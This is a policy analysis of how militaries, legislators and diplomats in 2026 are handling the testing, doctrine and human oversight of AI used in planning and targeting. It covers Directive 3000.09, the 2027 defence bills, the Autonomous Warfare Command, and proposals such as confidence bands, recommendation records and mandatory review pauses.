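Slow institutions explain most of the delay in training and doctrine, but in testing, brittleness matters just as much. Kane and Chaudhry describe the Pentagon's traditional approach as "test now, deploy forever". This suits shells and missiles, because the thousandth one should behave like the first. It also works fairly well for a simple detector, as long as its parameters stay fixed and it is used in the conditions it was tested in. Language models do many tasks and change constantly, so a test of one version on one task is soon out of date.

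Suppose a full evaluation takes 90 days and a company releases a new version every 60. When the testers approve a version, its successor has already been out for 30 days. Units can therefore use either an approved model that is already out of date or the latest model, which is still untested. Running evaluations in parallel does not solve this, because each still takes 90 days.

The number of tests grows as well. In May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of companies whose advanced models it allows on its most secret networks from one to eight, without adding evaluation staff to match. If each company released four versions a year and officers used them for 20 kinds of task, there would be 640 combinations to test each year, compared with one for a detector that does a single job and is updated annually. Testing only a few tasks and assuming the rest are similar would be risky. Kane and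 Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Those models are now old, but the wide range is a reason to test each model on the work it will do.

Doctrine writers could still deal with this without predicting what the next model will do. They could require every unit to run the same set of test cases on each new version before using it, and to keep the old version for dangerous tasks until the new one passes. Such a rule is necessary because AI is brittle, but a slow institution will adopt it late. The 30-day target in the January 2026 strategy adds to the pressure on testers because it sets a deadline without giving them a faster way to test.

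The Pentagon's missed demonstrations show how hard it can be to tell whether unreliable AI or slow institutions are causing a delay. The first demonstrations of the strategy's seven "pace-setting projects" were due in July 2026. They were meant to show that small teams could improve AI quickly in near-operational conditions, and that the strategy had produced something the department could use widely. The Pentagon missed the deadline and, according to Kane and Chaudhry, had not commented on the projects' status by mid-August.

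Bureaucratic rules alone don't adequately explain the lag, because Hegseth had created a board that could waive any rule not set by law. The technology may not have been ready, or the rules may have been lifted before the people and equipment needed to replace the old process were in place, which is closer to Kane and Chaudhry's view. Some of the work may also be secret.

In the September speech that Harper reports, Mazol also said that the Pentagon is short of secure computing power and cannot use commercial data centres to train models on classified data. He did not connect this with the missed demonstrations, but such a shortage would delay a reliable model as much as a brittle one.

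## How commanders and governments have changed doctrine, oversight and decision time

Armed forces and legislatures have begun writing rules for military AI, though many of the newest are still drafts or plans. American senators want this work to go faster. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists the "slow and incomplete application" of battlefield lessons to training and doctrine among the problems that military operations exposed in 2026.

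### What doctrine requires of a commander

The US Air Force published a doctrine note on AI in April 2025. It treats AI as an aid to commanders, who stay accountable for their decisions. The service uses doctrine notes to develop ideas it hasn't settled yet, so commanders can use the note as guidance but don't have to follow it.

Britain's rules are firmer. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (November 2024), contains directions that staff must follow. Each main part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and teams must assess the ethical risks of the systems they build or buy. The directions implement five principles that the ministry adopted in 2022, one of which is that the people involved must have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs.

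For a commander, this means finding out what a system can and can't do before relying on it. That seems a sensible way to deal with opacity, a problem President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 largely leaves out. How much a commander needs to understand will depend on the task, since a mistaken supply forecast does less harm than a mistaken target.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon's largest reorganisation of late 2026 concerns drones more than advice to commanders. On 30 September Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must propose a commander to the president by 7 January 2027. The command should have an initial capability by 1 October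 2027.

The planned command's approved mission is to work with industry to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable unmanned systems while "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the drones cost to build. The mission statement doesn't mention human judgement or testing. The command does not exist yet, so it has no doctrine or requirements for officers.

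The president can create the command under existing law, but according to the National Law Review, the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth described may require legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command with its own budget line and the authority to run operational tests. It would also develop doctrine, which could help it turn test results into rules quickly. But a commander whose success depends on fielding drones would be judging whether those drones work, so the Pentagon would still need testers who answer to someone else.

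Funding is another problem for the new autonomous command. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported in October that the start-up funds were to come from a separate spending bill that might not pass. The White House budget director has since acknowledged that this kind of bill probably won't work, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion Defense*. Support in Congress for the command also looks tenuous, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

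On 1 October the Army's acting secretary nevertheless ordered the creation of an Army command for autonomous systems, and told the service to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems by fiscal year 2028. That fiscal year begins on 1 October 2027, the day the joint command is due to reach its initial capability. If the joint command then took the nominal 300 days to revise a joint publication, its first doctrine would appear in late July 2028, when Army units might already have been using the equipment for months.

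### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American rule on human control is Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapons that the Pentagon last revised in January 2023. The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets that a person has selected. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but some systems that defend ships and bases under a person's supervision are exempt.

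Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that "appropriate" has never been clearly defined. The lack of a definition was at least partly deliberate. In a 2018 paper for talks at the United Nations, the US government argued that no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. On this reading, people need not control the weapon by hand, but they must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use it. A captain who activates a ship's missile defences in the open ocean may have exercised enough judgement, even though the system then selects which incoming missiles to target. The captain would have to do more near a busy airport.

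Maven largely falls outside the directive because it is not a weapon. Suppose Maven identifies a building as a possible target, an officer approves the target and a ship fires a cruise missile at it. The missile is semi-autonomous at most, since a person selected its target. The directive does not require senior officials to review the software that identified the building, even if the officer approved the target within seconds.

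This arrangement made more sense when people compiled the target lists. NBC Palm Springs (2026) argues that the meaning of "appropriate" is "being stretched thin" as software feeds reviewers thousands of detections at once. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted by CSET, the Georgetown centre that studied Patriot and Aegis). That could be true even if those humans know very little about what they are approving.

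David Deptula, a retired general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. A system can move from support to control without any change to its software, because if reviewers gradually stop rejecting its recommendations, it is choosing the targets in practice. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the definitions over replacing them, but even a better definition of an autonomous weapon would not apply to a target list.

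### The rules before Congress

The defence authorisation act for 2026 mainly ordered the Pentagon to set up bodies and write standards, and the Pentagon has missed several of the deadlines. According to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, the administration has also disputed Congress's authority to impose limits that stem from the act, or has refused outright to follow them.

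Both versions of the bill for 2027 would regulate AI that helps people choose targets. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares them in detail.

| | Senate committee's version | House version |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting | Directive 3000.09 would extend to systems that "materially influence" decisions to use force |
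| Human control | Commanders can supervise, intervene and stop the use of force, and understand the context | The Pentagon writes its own requirements |
| Training | Staff learn to question and override outputs | The revised directive must cover training |
| Testing | Realistic conditions, with attempts to interfere | The revised directive must cover testing |
| Failures | A central record of incidents | A programme for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities |

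The Senate committee would also ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, though not from choosing nuclear targets, as Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed. The House bill is less detailed and would add a framework for deploying new AI models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

The Senate committee's testing rules would address brittleness directly by requiring the Pentagon's test office to confirm that systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. The committee's remedy for opacity is weaker. Systems would have to record the data and logic behind target selection, but nobody can record the logic of a neural network in a form that a person could follow. In practice, the record would probably hold the inputs, the score and the name of the model.

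These rules would only partly have guarded against a mistake like the one at Minab. Commanders there could already supervise the strike and call it off, but they did not know that the building was a school. Just Security notes that the bills largely neglect target development, the stage at which the old record caused the error, and do not limit how many targets a headquarters may approve in a day. They also do not specify how much time a reviewer needs. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

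An earlier bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin contained a clearer standard. It would have let the Pentagon waive the ban on autonomous weapons that kill without appropriate human judgement, but only in extraordinary circumstances and if the system made no more errors than trained people doing the same job. The committee removed the waiver, which makes the ban stricter but also drops the comparison with human error. Supporters of fielding AI quickly should want that comparison back for systems the law allows, because their best argument is that the software makes fewer mistakes than people.

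None of these rules was law by early December. The House narrowly passed its bill in July. The Senate never debated its own bill after a procedural vote failed 50–46 that month. Democrats objected to the war with Iran and to the bill's cost (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). Committee staff have been negotiating a compromise. On 3 December the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, began the process for passing a larger package that might include the compromise, with votes expected the following week (Richman (2026), *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*).

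If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, the bills expire and a Democratic Congress starts again. The AI rules might still survive. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Jack Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, and the committee's AI rules largely follow a bill he wrote with Senator Chris Coons.

### Fewer people to do the checking

The Senate committee would give the Pentagon's independent test office more work while the Pentagon is shrinking it. Hegseth halved the office's staff in 2025, and the latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. A law requiring realistic tests will achieve little if the office can only afford to review the sellers' own test results.

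Similarly, the civilian-harm programme still has its written policies but few of its staff. Critics of the programme had argued that commanders already applied the laws of war and that extra reviews made operations less effective. The Independent also reports that the Trump administration lowered the level of authority needed for lethal force and widened the categories of target. Both changes would give senior officers fewer chances to question a strike. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would protect a civilian-harm office by law, but none of the senators' bills systematically requires a civilian-harm assessment before the military deploys an AI system.

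Maven also lets the military do the same work with fewer people. According to CSET, a 20-person team in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. For the same number of targets, the smaller team has a hundredth of the working hours for each. Some of the 2,000 were presumably copying data between systems, so the time spent on judgement may not have fallen as much. But a smaller team is less likely to include someone who knows that a barracks has become a school.

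AI companies impose some limits through their contracts. OpenAI bars the Pentagon from using its models to direct autonomous weapons or make "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Using a model to rank targets for an officer to approve might comply with both restrictions, even if the officer barely checks the rankings.

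### International talks

The 128 parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 to discuss weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but arms producers including the United States, Russia and Israel objected, as Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports. The convention can't adopt anything unless every party agrees.

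The conference's chair proposed two years of negotiations on a binding agreement, while the United States preferred five more years of work on a non-binding one. Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028. The U.S. Wanted Slower Talks* describes the compromise, which gives countries two years to "elaborate" an instrument that may have no legal force. Diplomats who took part said Russian delegates obstructed the talks over procedure.

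A binding treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover most of the software in this field, because a person makes the final decision when a headquarters uses Maven. The United States said that President Trump and President Xi Jinping had discussed human control of these weapons in the same week (Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*), but such talks are not binding.

On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI. Britain will pursue it when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. It is still only a proposal, and it concerns AI in general rather than targeting specifically.

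### Thinking before asking the machine

A commander can change how a staff uses AI without waiting for Congress or a treaty. To prevent anchoring, in which the first answer people see limits what they consider afterwards, Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners think about a problem before they put it to a language model.

The War College has tried a mild version of this. In its July 2025 game, discouraging a team from using AI early on did not stop the players from becoming attached to Donovan's flawed plan. A stricter version would require each planner to write down a preferred option, and what would make it fail, before seeing the software's recommendation.

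This might add half an hour to planning that takes a day, but a reviewer with 20 seconds per target couldn't do it. The experiments on human review modestly support it, mainly where people can check the advice against their own evidence.

Wilcox and Metcalf also want staff to stop using AI whenever it starts to weaken their understanding of the plan. This is harder to apply, because people who have lost track of a plan may not realise it. A commander could instead schedule the stops, for example by having staff brief the plan once a day with the software off. No trial has shown how much understanding this would restore.

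### Confidence bands

Kreps proposes that armed services and their allies agree on what to do at each level of confidence. A high score could allow immediate action, a medium score would require human review, and a low score would require staff to collect more information. This would stop two allies from treating the same output differently. Some forces already use thresholds, but the common standard is only a proposal.

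Sorting detections into confidence bands can save a lot of review time. Suppose software finds 1,000 possible missile launchers, 600 with high confidence, 300 with medium and 100 with low, and each takes ten minutes to review. Reviewing all of them would take about 167 hours, while reviewing only the medium band would take 50. But if 95% of the high-confidence detections are right, the 30 wrong ones would not be reviewed.

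Brittle software can give wrong detections high confidence scores. If snow cuts the accuracy of the 600 detections in the high band to 60%, 240 wrong ones go through while the reviewers are busy with the medium band. Reviewing a random 60 of the 600 would take ten hours and reveal the problem, because it would find about 24 errors instead of the usual three or so. The unit could then stop acting on high scores until engineers had corrected them.

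The confidence bands in Kreps's scheme should also depend on what is near the target. A 95% chance that a target is a launcher may be enough in an empty desert but far too little beside a hospital. The bands would not have helped at Minab, where confidence in the old record stayed high throughout. There is no published trial of the scheme, and the overconfident program in the Air Force's 2021 test is a good reason to run one before adopting it.

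### A record with each recommendation

Kreps also wants every AI recommendation to carry a timestamp, the model version, the threshold in use and the supporting evidence. Commanders could then find out why a strike went wrong. The Senate committee's bill would require something similar, but no common standard is in force yet.

If software fills in the record automatically, it adds almost no delay to each decision. Most of the work falls to engineers and to the investigators who have to read all of the record. A record cannot prevent the first mistake, but it might prevent the next if investigators can use it to trace, for instance, every false detection in a week to one new version of a model.

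A recommendation generated by software in February 2026 would carry that date even if it relied on a ten-year-old database entry. The record would therefore also need the date of each piece of evidence, and the reviewer would have to see those dates before the strike. This seems the easiest improvement available, but it only works if people act on what they see. At Minab, commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence.

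Unofficial tools leave no such record, so Kreps recommends giving troops approved alternatives and having units report any unapproved ones they still use. Troops already have approved alternatives through GenAI.mil. But reporting unapproved tools means admitting to breaking a rule, which soldiers are unlikely to do unless commanders promise not to punish them.

### Breaking models in training

Wilcox and Metcalf think planners should make a model fail in training before they rely on it in operations. A staff might give it a false map, contradictory orders or an enemy who acts absurdly, and see whether its answers change. The practice is meant to counter automation bias, because planners who have seen a model make an obvious error, such as routing a battalion across a lake, find it harder to trust the software blindly.

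Having staffs break their models in training takes time, but it doesn't slow decisions in battle. Parts of this approach are already in use. The Navy has long warned Aegis crews that the system can fail, and the Army's staff college has taught students to override AI outputs. The evidence that this works is only indirect, such as the contrast between Patriot and Aegis crews. Nobody has compared staffs who broke their models with staffs who didn't.

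Kreps proposes exercises that give several units identical inputs and compare what they do. Organisers could also plant known mistakes among the AI's recommendations and count how many the reviewers catch. If a unit caught 18 of 30, its commander would have a rough catch rate of 60%, and could then halve the review time to see how far the rate fell. The unit would have to repeat the exercise whenever its AI model changed.

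### Keeping a fixed pause

Militaries could require a minimum delay before some decisions, however fast the software becomes. A delay guards against the pressure to act quickly that Petrov resisted in 1983, and against planners checking less to meet a deadline. The US military already does something similar for planned strikes, where people normally review the target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the attack. None of the proposals before Congress would set a minimum time for review.

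How much the delay matters depends on the target. A launcher that is about to move would do so before a two-day wait ended, so the rule would have to apply to fixed targets and exempt urgent self-defence.

Taking a second look at each target might be manageable even in a fast campaign. Airwars, cited by Just Security, counted 17,000 targets in the American and Israeli campaign in Iran over 40 days, or about 425 a day. If checking a recent image took ten minutes, nine analysts working eight hours each could cover them all. Getting the recent images could be much harder, because satellites and drones would also be needed for other tasks and clouds would hide some sites.

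No experiment has measured how many mistaken strikes a fixed pause prevents. A pause would probably prevent very few if the staff spent it rereading the same file, so the rule should require new evidence as well as a pause.
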